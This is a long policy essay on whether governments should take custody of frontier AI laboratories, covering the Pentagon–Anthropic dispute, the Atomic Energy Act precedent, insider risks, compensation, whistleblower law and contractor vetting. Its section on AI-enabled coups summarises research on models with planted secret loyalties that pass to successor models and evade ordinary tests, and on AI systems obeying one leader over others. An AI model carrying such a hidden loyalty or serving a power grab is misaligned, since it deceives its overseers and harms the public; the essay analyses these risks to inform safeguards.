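After nine months of pressure, the department still did not have an unrestricted Claude. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan repost. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions well beyond the two in the court record. According to the same article, which cites CNBC, American forces had used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use Mythos.

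The pressure may have worked better on Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such objections, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A government that can choose among several laboratories may be able to get the terms it wants without coercing any of them, as long as one of the best laboratories is willing to accept those terms.

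None of this amounted to custody. The designation kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems but left Anthropic in charge of its weights, staff and other customers. The Commerce Department's licence letter in June, while in force, gave officials much more control over access than anything the Pentagon tried.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

An example of custody by statute is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the US atomic bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and the Commission took over at the start of 1947. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and promised compensation to any private owner. The Commission also owned nearly all the plants that could produce this material. No company could legally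 own fissile material until Congress changed the law in 1964.

The Atomic Energy Commission decided what its sites made and who could have it, while companies and universities hired the scientists and ran the sites. The University of California continued to run Los Alamos, and General Electric, which had recently replaced DuPont, ran Hanford. The Commission inherited roughly 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractor employees. A law like the Atomic Energy Act could put AI model weights in public ownership and have the government pay the existing laboratories to operate them.

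But Congress had a much easier task in 1946. The government already owned the bombs, the material and most of the plants, so the Act mainly moved them from one part of the state to another. Hardly anyone had a claim for compensation, and no commercial customers depended on the product.

### Why AI is harder to hold

Plutonium comes from a few enormous plants, and inspectors can weigh it to find out whether any has been stolen. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

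Copies of frontier models also exist outside the laboratory. Cloud companies run them for customers, and the government has had versions of Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. Officials who took over a company's headquarters would still have to find every other copy and decide who could keep one.

Because the chips are physical, a government could guard them much as it guards a plutonium plant. But many sit in the data centres of cloud companies that serve thousands of other customers, so seizing a laboratory would not necessarily secure its computing power. For this reason, the Cairo Review expects control over releases to involve laboratories, cloud providers and governments together. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable in a bomb for decades.

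*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, calls an existing model a depreciating asset and estimates that it would fall behind the best commercial models within a few months. To keep the lead, a government would need to keep making new models, which requires the people who know how to build them.

### Researchers who can resign

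The government can legally take a company's property, but it cannot make the staff stay or contribute ideas. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The government could still prosecute researchers who took secrets with them.

jhallard describes a thought experiment in which a laboratory gradually gives way to the government. First it hands over an existing model on the government's terms. Then it supplies its newest one, which turns out to refuse some military tasks because of how the company trained it. The government compels the company to retrain the model, and the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors take fright, the government guarantees the company's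 debts in return for seats on its board, and the new clearance rules divide the staff. In the end the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The author presents this as a story, but several of its assumptions are plausible. The best researchers are often rich enough to leave whenever they like, and many chose their employer partly for its mission. Much of what they know is not written down, since laboratories often cannot explain why one training run succeeds and another disappoints. Money may not be enough to replace them. jhallard notes that Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and, as of early 2026, still had not caught up with the leaders. According to the Cairo Review, even China would risk this kind of damage if it nationalised a leading laboratory, despite its much greater power over companies.

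The atomic programme had the same problem. Many scientists left Los Alamos for universities soon after the war. In April 1947 the new commissioners told Truman that the United States had no atomic bomb ready for use. The government owned the parts for some, but the teams that had assembled the wartime bombs had broken up.

If a national project had most of the computing power, many researchers might stay despite their objections, because researchers go where it is. The Manhattan Project recruited brilliant people to remote sites with strict rules, although the war against Hitler helped motivate them. Keeping researchers on a contractor's payroll would also avoid federal salary limits, which cap most government employees' pay at around $200,000 a year. Departures would do less damage if AI systems come to do most of the research, as Aschenbrenner expects, because the government would need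 fewer people to stay.

### What compensation would cost

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gives a public price for at least one laboratory. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The newspaper then gives a value of about $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The two valuations cannot both describe the whole company, because the first implies about 18.1 billion shares and the second about 13.1 billion. One of them may leave out some classes of shares.

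| Assumption | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower share count, offer price | 13.1 billion × $83 | $1.1 trillion |
| Higher share count, offer price | 18.1 billion × $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| Higher share count, first day's close | 18.1 billion × $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Offer price plus 30 percent | $1.5 trillion × 1.3 | $2.0 trillion |

The last row allows for the premium that buyers of whole companies usually pay. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be about $68 billion a year. Three laboratories at that price would cost $4.5 trillion. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own because it belongs to Alphabet.

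The government would receive a valuable business, so the net cost could be far lower. But much of the price reflects investors' hopes of selling AI to the whole world, and locking the best models away for security would destroy some of that value just after the government had paid for it. Officials also could not easily save money by threatening the company first and buying it after the shares had fallen, because courts setting compensation generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking.

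Buying half the shares would cost half as much as buying them all, but it might not bring control, since a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Taking only a copy of the weights would be cheapest, but the company would still have its own copy, and insiders who could already reach it would keep their access.

### The handover

Suppose that Congress starts debating a takeover in January, passes the law in June and sets the transfer for December. For most of a year, everyone in the laboratory will know that new rules and vetting are coming. A foreign agent who expects to fail the new checks has a deadline for copying the weights. An engineer who hates the plan has a new grievance, perhaps shared by half her team. The chief executive keeps full authority until the transfer and may want a private copy of the model before then.

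A wave of ordinary departures would make rogue insiders harder to notice. If 30 employees leave in a normal month, the security team can check what each of them downloaded, but it probably cannot do that for 300. Some of those 300 will also take files out of habit or sentiment. In 1947 the FBI arrested two former army sergeants who had taken secret papers home from Los Alamos as souvenirs in 1946, while the army was waiting to hand over the programme.

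Merging laboratories adds another danger, because the simplest way to get their staff working together is to combine their access lists. Suppose each of five laboratories lets 100 people access its model's weights, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rogue. The chance that at least one rogue insider can access a particular model is then about 10 percent. If the lists are combined so that everyone can access all five models, the chance rises to about 39 percent. Keeping the lists separate until someone has reviewed each name would avoid this, but it would delay the cooperation that justified the merger.

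Researchers who applied for new clearances on the day the law passed, and waited the average time for contractors' staff, would get an answer about eight months later, two months after the transfer. Until then, the government would have to trust the company's old checks or stop the work. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice because its founding Act required the FBI to investigate people the army had already cleared.

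Responsibility would also be unclear for a while. The company's security staff know what normal activity looks like in their logs, but they may be looking for other jobs and may no longer have the authority to lock out a senior researcher. The incoming officials would have that authority but would not yet know the systems. If an alarm goes off, each group may assume the other is dealing with it. A lawsuit could add to the confusion, because a judge might suspend the transfer after the company had handed over only half the passwords.

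A sudden seizure would give insiders less time to copy the weights than a long debate in Congress would. But it would also give officials no time to learn the systems, would probably anger more of the staff, and is the route a court is most likely to reverse. A negotiated transfer could keep more of the staff, but the negotiations would warn anyone who wanted to steal something. Whichever route the government chose, it could limit the danger by freezing the access lists on the day the plan became public. It could also leave the laboratory's existing head of security in charge, with written authority over everyone, including the chief executive, until a named official signed for the weights.

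## Who the dangerous insiders are after a transfer

A transfer to state custody changes who the project's insiders are. Some of the people who ran the laboratory lose their access, much of the technical staff keeps it, and officials who have never worked for an AI company gain it.

| Group | In a private laboratory | In a national project |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Decide who may use the strongest model and for what | Lose the final say, though they may still manage the staff |
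| Researchers | Handle the weights, training data and code | Keep this access if they get a clearance, which most foreign researchers cannot |
| Contractors, such as cloud companies | Run copies of the model and maintain the data centres | Keep their access if the government approves them |
| Security officials | Advise from outside | Can read the logs and staff files, and often enter the systems they guard |
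| Agency heads | Buy the model on the company's terms | Direct what the model is for |
| The president's staff | Have whatever the company offers them | Pass on orders in the president's name and see the results |

Lone employees and foreign agents are still a danger after the transfer, though there may be fewer of them. An engineer with a grudge may still edit the same dataset, now with a security clearance. Foreign intelligence services will still approach researchers, and they will have a new reason to approach the officials who supervise those researchers. Security staff are also a risk because they can read everyone's logs and may be able to alter them. Edward Snowden had worked for NSA contractors as a systems administrator, and administrators can reach a great many files because they keep the systems running.

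The danger from leaders changes more. Suppose the secretary of war tells a small team that he needs an unlogged copy of the model to plan a secret operation. His case is almost the same as that of the chief executive with a private model, but he is much better placed. He can classify the work, so colleagues outside the team may not ask about it. He has many officials working for him, whereas the chief executive had to outmanoeuvre the officials who regulated him. Most importantly, he already has soldiers and weapons, while a chief executive who wants to rule a country has to use his model to gain soldiers, weapons or votes.

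Many generals and presidents have seized power, but very few companies have. The best-known exception, the East India Company, conquered much of India, but it had its own army. Officials do face some limits that executives don't. Voters can remove a president after four years, whereas Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg. Those limits have held partly because soldiers and civil servants would refuse to help a president ignore them.

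### AI systems as accomplices

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and enough members got inside to vote down the decree, which lasted about six hours. If Yoon had had machines to send that obeyed only him, the vote might never have taken place.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Like Aschenbrenner, they start from the possibility that AI systems could replace the people whose cooperation a plotter now needs. They then describe three ways a small group might exploit this change.

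One risk is that a head of state could openly have military AI systems built to follow his orders above anyone else's, and present this as an ordinary chain of command. Nobody would need to hide anything until he gave an illegal order and the systems carried it out.

Another is a secret loyalty, which someone who controls training could plant in a model. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering might affect every later system. The group could wait until the army and the civil service relied on these systems before using them. Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that current models could carry out such a plan applies here too, but the report is about later, more capable systems.

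The third is exclusive access. If a project's best internal model were far ahead of anything outside, the few people who could use it would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff for strategy, hacking, weapons design and propaganda, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. Anyone with the authority to decide who may log in could arrange this without tampering.

State custody affects each of these dangers differently. An army could replace soldiers with AI from a private supplier, so state custody doesn't cause that danger. But if one project supplies the whole government, one secret loyalty could reach all of it, whereas an army that buys from several laboratories might notice that one model behaves strangely. Exclusive access is nearly the purpose of a secure national project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise governments to avoid centralising AI development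 unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups from the start. Their argument is a forecast, since no one has carried out a coup of this kind and, as far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, the systems it would need do not exist yet.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premises of people who want a national project. Advocates of a race say that superintelligence would let one country defeat any other, including a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, the few people who control the system, whether in a company, the project's leadership or the national security establishment, would have a comparable advantage over the rest of their own country. Americans would then depend on those people's goodwill and competence, despite the protections in the Constitution.

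The weakest step in this argument is inferring power at home from power abroad. A weapon that can disable a foreign missile force may be of little use for governing a city, and nuclear weapons have not made American presidents into dictators. The argument is stronger for superintelligence than for most weapons, however, because superintelligence could watch people, write propaganda and do the work of officials who resigned. The argument also creates a difficulty for Aschenbrenner, who needs the system to be powerful enough to justify a government takeover of the labs but still controllable by the old institutions.

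### One project against several

Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines what would change if Western countries merged their AGI development into one project. They call it a rough research note and mainly conclude that nobody should be confident of the answer. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

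Part of this effect comes from losing rival laboratories, which employ people who understand frontier models well enough to expose malpractice and who have a commercial reason to do so. Without them, a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. Competition also makes laboratories sell good models cheaply and soon. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself for years, which would widen the gap between its leaders and everyone else.

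The project would also become closer to the government. Officials will work with frontier laboratories in any case, but their attention is limited, and the president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Closer supervision would reduce the risk from a rogue project director but increase the risk from the president.

A government could design a project with limited power. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. In a more drastic version, the project would carry out only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies. But Forethought doubts such limits would last. A laboratory with competitors has to sell its models to stay in business, while a monopoly sells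 them because a policy requires it. A powerful project might persuade the government to change that policy, or might ignore it.

Supporters of a single project have three replies. The most obvious is that one project has fewer access points. This is only partly true, because some weaknesses depend on the number of projects and others on their total size. Merging five laboratories into one removes four security systems, but the staff and buildings remain unless someone cuts jobs or closes sites. If the government then doubles the staff to go faster, there could be more people to bribe than before.

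Supporters also expect stronger security, since a national project would have more money and direct help from the intelligence agencies. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the project's weights would be harder to steal. But they suspect that the government could protect several laboratories or require them to protect themselves, and that a single project would attract more determined attacks. They admit they are not security experts. If only a single project can be protected well enough to stop a leading intelligence service, that is probably the best reason to reject their conclusion.

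The remaining reply is that one project would race less, because it would have no Western competitor and, with all the computing power in one place, might get far enough ahead of China to slow down when the work became dangerous. Yet teams inside the project might still compete, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories. A project founded to win a race would also be politically hard to stop. Katzke and Futerman add that a system built in a race would come out of a hurried, secret process with no public input, which is a poor way to decide who should control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and presidents generally gain power in wartime.

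Katzke and Futerman think that states could avoid the race. In their simple model, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1, so neither would start one if it trusted the other. They want inspections because that trust is hard to establish. If they are right, the desire to reduce racing is a reason for an agreement with China but only a weak one for a national project.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see less benefit in having several projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it soon. They accept that more developers might make a seizure of power less likely, but they call the overall effect on the distribution of power "unclear", because several laboratories could still produce enormous inequality and someone who wanted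 power could still use extortion.

Barnett and Scher disagree with Davidson and Hadshar about a great deal, but both groups expect a national project to reduce the danger from ordinary criminals and increase the danger from rulers. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project low on the risk of misuse by malicious or careless people, and high on the risk of a bad permanent outcome such as a stable dictatorship. They rate a world of lightly regulated companies high for misuse and medium for dictatorship. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and Barnett and Scher reject both options in favour of an international halt.

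They disagree mainly about what else might go wrong. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that escape human control below 10 percent, so the risk of dictatorship weighs heavily in their comparison. Someone who considered such a catastrophe likely might accept more risk of dictatorship if a single project made it easier to stop in time. Having several governments run the project would be another way to keep one ruler from controlling it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, but the organisation does not plan to continue most of the work.

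### An illustrative calculation

Custody can reduce the number of people who might misuse a model while making each attempt more likely to succeed. A calculation with invented numbers, limited to attempts to seize power, shows how the two effects compare.

If five private laboratories each give 200 people access to their best model, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance of making an attempt in any year, the expected number of attempts is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 a year. If one national project instead gives access to 300 people, and government vetting halves the chance to 0.05 percent, the expected number falls to 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15 a year.

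Next, suppose that an attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time when rival laboratories can resist with similar models, and 10 percent of the time when the project has no rival. The expected number of successful seizures is then 0.010 a year with five laboratories and 0.015 with one project. Under these assumptions, custody makes the country less safe even though it reduces the number of attempts by 85 percent.

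Custody reduces seizures only if the monopoly multiplies a plotter's chance of success by less than about 6.7 (1.0 ÷ 0.15). That limit is the product of two assumed factors, 3.3 from having fewer people with access and 2 from better vetting. The limit would be 3.3 if vetting made no difference, and 2 if vetting worked but the merged project kept all 1,000 people.

The head of government needs a separate entry because he is not one of the 300, nobody vets him, and he is in office whether or not there is a national project. Custody changes only how easily he can use the model. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that he tries to keep or extend his power illegally with AI. Suppose also that his chance of success is 5 percent if he has to get the model from companies that may refuse, and 25 percent if he commands the only project.

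| | Five private laboratories | One national project |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000 | 300 |
| Yearly chance that each makes an attempt | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expected attempts a year | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Expected seizures by people with access | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Yearly chance that the head of government tries | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that he succeeds | 5% | 25% |
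| Expected seizures by the head of government | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0105 | 0.0175 |

When the head of government is included, the monopoly need only multiply other people's chance of success by more than about 5.3 for custody to do more harm than good. If the yearly chance that he tries were 5 percent, custody would increase the risk from him by 0.010, as much as it could remove by stopping every other insider completely.

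An estimate of one attempt a year by laboratory staff is surely far too high, since there is no known case of anyone trying to seize a country this way. If the staff's rates were a hundred times lower in both cases, the limit of 6.7 would stay the same for the staff alone. But the private laboratories' staff would then account for only 0.0001 expected seizures a year, while custody would still add 0.002 through the head of government, twenty times as much. The answer therefore depends more on the head of government if the staff are more trustworthy.

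The calculation also treats everyone with access as equally dangerous, although a project director could do far more damage than a junior engineer. And it omits theft, where custody looks best. Rival models don't stop an employee from copying the weights or selling them to a foreign government, so if the same rates applied to attempted theft, custody would cut attempts from 1.0 to 0.15 with almost no offsetting loss. On these assumptions, custody protects fairly well against lone employees and foreign agents, but badly against leaders.

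### What staff can report from a secret project

People inside an organisation are often the first to learn that its leaders are abusing their power. Former OpenAI employees could tell Reuters that the company's security was weak, though they risked a lawsuit and some friendships. If the same facts were classified, telling a reporter could be a crime under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest exception.

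Secrecy also makes abuse harder to recognise. In a project with strict compartments, a researcher may know that a team on another floor has an unlogged model without knowing why. He can't ask an outside expert whether this is normal, and there may be no other laboratory where he could ask a friend.

Someone who wants to report a problem has several official routes, but his protection depends on his employer. The main whistleblower law for federal employees does not cover the intelligence agencies. Contractors' employees are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", under a scheme that began as a trial in 2013 and that Congress made permanent in 2016. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, since experts disagree about the dangers and their timing. The contractor law also largely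 excludes work for intelligence agencies. A researcher could therefore lose this protection if the government moved his project from an ordinary part of the Department of War to the National Security Agency.

A separate law, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, covers intelligence staff. It lets an employee report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke the employee's security clearance in retaliation. If an agency does so, the employee can generally appeal to inspectors general but not to an ordinary court.

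An intelligence officer used this procedure in August 2019 to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not pass it on, because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the law did not cover it. One of their reasons was that the president is not a member of the intelligence community. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and the White House released it in late September after the matter became public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

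The complaint did reach Congress, but the system nearly failed in the case that matters most for an AI project, where the accused is the person at the top. The officer also needed to know only what had been said in a telephone call, whereas a researcher who suspected that a model had a secret loyalty would have to explain months of technical evidence to an inspector general who might have nobody able to assess it.

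### Access at the president's discretion

The president can give people insider access more or less at will. In January 2025 Trump authorised new White House staff to have access to Top Secret material for up to six months while investigators completed the usual checks. Natalie Harp, an aide close to him, had not been through those checks after more than a year in her job, according to an MS Now report recounted by Homeland Security Newswire. She reportedly declined several times to start them and submitted the forms only after Trump intervened. She has since received a clearance.

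A new president has good reason to grant temporary access, because he cannot leave important posts empty for months. Nothing in the report suggests that Harp misused what she saw. But a national AI project would rely on the promise that only investigated people could reach the model. The president could make an exception for an aide, a relative or a donor, and the project's security staff would have no authority to stop him.

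He can also remove people by withdrawing their security clearances. In a 1988 case about a worker at a Navy submarine base, the Supreme Court ruled that the body that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the judgment belongs to the executive branch. Courts have sometimes intervened when a withdrawal looked like retaliation. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the withdrawal of Mark Zaid's clearance while his lawsuit continued. Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

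A president can use this power against a whole company. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to withdraw the clearance of Christopher Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne, pending a review. A researcher who angers the president can usually carry on working in a private laboratory, but in a classified project he could lose his access the same day. If no other employer worked on frontier AI, he could lose his career as well.

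The atomic programme lost its best-known scientist in this way. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after hearings that dwelt on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past friendships with communists. He had kept his access during the war, when General Groves needed him, but by 1954 powerful officials disliked his advice.

### Which safeguards would restrain leaders

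Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most detailed public plan for making such a project safe. She takes no position on whether the government should create one. She also leaves the concentration of power outside her scope, so it is unfair to fault her design for not solving that problem. How far the design would help with it still matters, because a government that adopted the plan might assume that it had also dealt with the risk from leaders.

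She proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints, not just record them. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, examines technical disagreements. The researcher could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for him, and he could appeal the result. This would help against a manager who ignored a safety problem, but it would do little against the president or the project's director if the final appeal went to one of them. The federal office that protects whistleblowers has also said it is "untested" whether existing law covers people who use such channels.

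Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules would give even junior technical staff the power to stop a training run. Whoever did so would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota lets factory workers stop a production line on a similar principle. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could exploit the rule, and relies on the early review to limit the damage. The president could also order an immediate halt. But a president who wanted to misuse a finished model would not need a training run, and the rules give no one on the project the power to stop him from using it.

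The board is the most promising part. It would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it binding authority over each new stage of training and the internal use of finished models. The most important decisions would require a supermajority. The board would be much stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose advice the Department of Energy may reject.

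Such a board could restrain a leader who was not rogue. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government cared only about national survival, it would accept the 10 percent chance of disaster for all of humanity, but a board that judged only technical safety could refuse.

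The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be less useful against someone who wanted power. She confines it to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to the political leadership, because she does not want the board itself to become too powerful. If the president wanted to use a perfectly reliable model to watch his opponents, the board would have no grounds to object. He might also be able to change its membership. The president would choose the members with the Senate's consent, as he does for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson. A president who could not dismiss a member could try withdrawing her security clearance.

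Auditors have the same weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general who would have technical staff, could demand records, and would report to Congress. That would make an unlogged model much harder to hide. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials.

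Only one item in the design is explicitly about a seizure of power. A planning division, perhaps within the Department of Defense, would prepare for an attempted coup by people inside the project, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. This might work well against a project director, but it would probably fail against a defence secretary or a president, because the soldiers and planners would answer to the person they were supposed to stop.

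Another safeguard would be a model that refuses illegal orders. Soldiers may refuse such orders, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would likewise have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, whoever asks. The American government has recently been moving the other way. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War insisted on being allowed all lawful uses and treated a supplier's built-in restrictions as a security risk.

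Refusal would also last only until someone retrained the model. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could help if Congress extended its authority, so that a supermajority of its members had to approve removing the restriction or running a version without it. Outside experts would also need to test the model for secret loyalties, since a model that refused everyone except the person it secretly served would pass an ordinary test. All this would require an act of Congress, which a president who disliked the limits could veto.

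## Government vetting and protection for laboratories that stay private

Leaving the laboratories in private hands avoids giving a president the only frontier model. But it does little about rogue staff unless the government can help protect companies it does not run. The government already does this for arms makers. About 10,000 American companies are cleared contractors, which the government has approved to do classified work under its security rules.

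### How a company becomes a cleared contractor

A company cannot simply apply. The process goes roughly as follows.

1. A government agency or an existing cleared contractor sponsors the company because a particular contract requires access to classified information.
2. The company signs a security agreement and reports who owns and runs it. DCSA, the agency that investigates individuals for clearances, checks what it reports.
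3. The company's top manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme obtain clearances, and usually so does the chairman of the board. All of them must be American citizens. Other directors can do without a clearance if the board formally excludes them from classified matters.
4. The company deals with any foreign ownership, control or influence. Among other things, it must report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of a class of its shares. A foreigner who controls the company may have to sign a proxy agreement, which gives his votes to American citizens whom the government has approved. He keeps the profits and a say in a few big decisions, such as selling the company, but he cannot run it.
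5. DCSA grants the company a facility clearance. The company can then sponsor employees for their own clearances if their work requires it.
6. The company runs an insider-threat programme. It trains staff, monitors its classified computers, compares personnel records with security records and reports worrying signs to the government.
7. DCSA inspectors visit, interview staff and rate the company's security. After serious failures they can suspend or cancel the clearance, and the company may lose its contract.

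The rules on managers and owners are the most relevant to a rogue executive because they can separate running a company from controlling its secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, did not have access to some of the company's most secret government work. A proxy agreement goes further by removing an owner's control without taking his property. Congress could adapt it for frontier laboratories, so that government-approved directors would decide who could use the strongest model while the chief executive ran the rest of the business.

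The contractor system has sometimes failed badly. Harold Martin, who worked for several cleared contractors, took secret files home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data, enough to hold 25 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Contractors did not have to run insider-threat programmes until that year, so his case is not a fair test of them.

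### How much of a laboratory the rules cover

The contractor rules protect classified information, but weights that a laboratory trains with its own money are not normally classified. A laboratory can therefore hold a facility clearance while an uncleared engineer edits the training data for its best model. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance when it admitted in February 2026 that its security standard could not handle sophisticated insiders.

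The laboratories' existing contracts bring only a small part of their work under these rules. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to provide their systems on the Department of War's classified networks. The engineers who install and maintain those systems need clearances. But the companies train the models beforehand in ordinary offices, and a secret loyalty planted during training would enter the classified network with the model.

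Under another presidential memorandum, NSPM-12, cloud companies that host classified government systems must also submit their technical settings for review, according to the National Law Review. A contractor that gives false assurances about its security may face a fraud suit. The government can impose such terms without owning shares in a company, but the company can avoid them by giving up the contract.

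The government could apply its security rules to a whole laboratory by classifying the model weights, but this would exclude most foreign researchers and make the model hard to sell. It could instead write similar rules for unclassified models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests starting from technology control plans, the written procedures by which companies with export-controlled technology decide who may see it. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for biological and cyber dangers, would also answer questions about their travel, contacts and money in certain countries. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something like a security clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

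This would greatly reduce the delays. If a laboratory hired 20 people a year into the most sensitive group, and each waited the 243 days that contractors' staff wait on average, about 13 would be waiting at any one time, compared with 670 at a laboratory that hired 1,000 people a year into cleared jobs.

The proposal has a gap because export rules govern information leaving a company. The engineer who doctors training examples takes no information out, so she would probably receive only light vetting unless the laboratory counted editing the training data as a way to disable safeguards.

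### An offer to willing companies

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, goes beyond classified work. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

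- sharing intelligence about threats
- staging joint attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses
- helping to vet staff
- doing security research that companies could not do alone
- improving the physical and computer security of data centres
- giving technical support like that for defence contractors.

The word "may" applies to the whole list, so a partnership could leave out vetting altogether.

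Government help with vetting would be particularly useful in California. State law there requires employers who hire an outside firm to investigate someone's character and background to describe the inquiry, get the person's permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. The Just Security article proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access.

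Such a recommendation could be unfair to the employee. A contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance normally receives the reasons in writing and can ask for a hearing. But if a laboratory quietly moved a researcher to other work on the government's advice, he might never learn that anyone had accused him. Congress could give researchers similar rights if it made the scheme permanent.

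The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. By early December, neither the government nor any laboratory appears to have announced a partnership under this provision or federal vetting of a laboratory's staff, though agencies may be doing such work without announcing it. The government did meet a 1 August deadline for a separate framework for reviewing new models, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

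The NSA's AI Security Center leads the work with companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the center belongs to a larger NSA unit that already helps defence contractors protect themselves. This makes it a natural partner against foreign agents, because the NSA may know which laboratories a foreign service is trying to enter. It is much less useful against a chief executive, who decides whether the company cooperates and what the center's staff may see.

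### Models that a company cannot switch off

NSPM-11 also limits a company's control over a model once the military depends on it. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of such a system, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose the army plans its supply convoys with a commercial model and the laboratory's chief executive comes to oppose the war. He could immediately cut off an ordinary subscription, so the memorandum would require the army to have its own copy or some other arrangement that he could not interrupt. The company would still own the model, but the government would decide how long to keep using it.

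Agencies must, as far as the law allows, cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), former NSA official Vinh Nguyen describes such terms as a way for the government to gain leverage over companies whose technology it cannot replace. He thinks the rule settles who controls a model in use but not who decides what the government may lawfully do with it.

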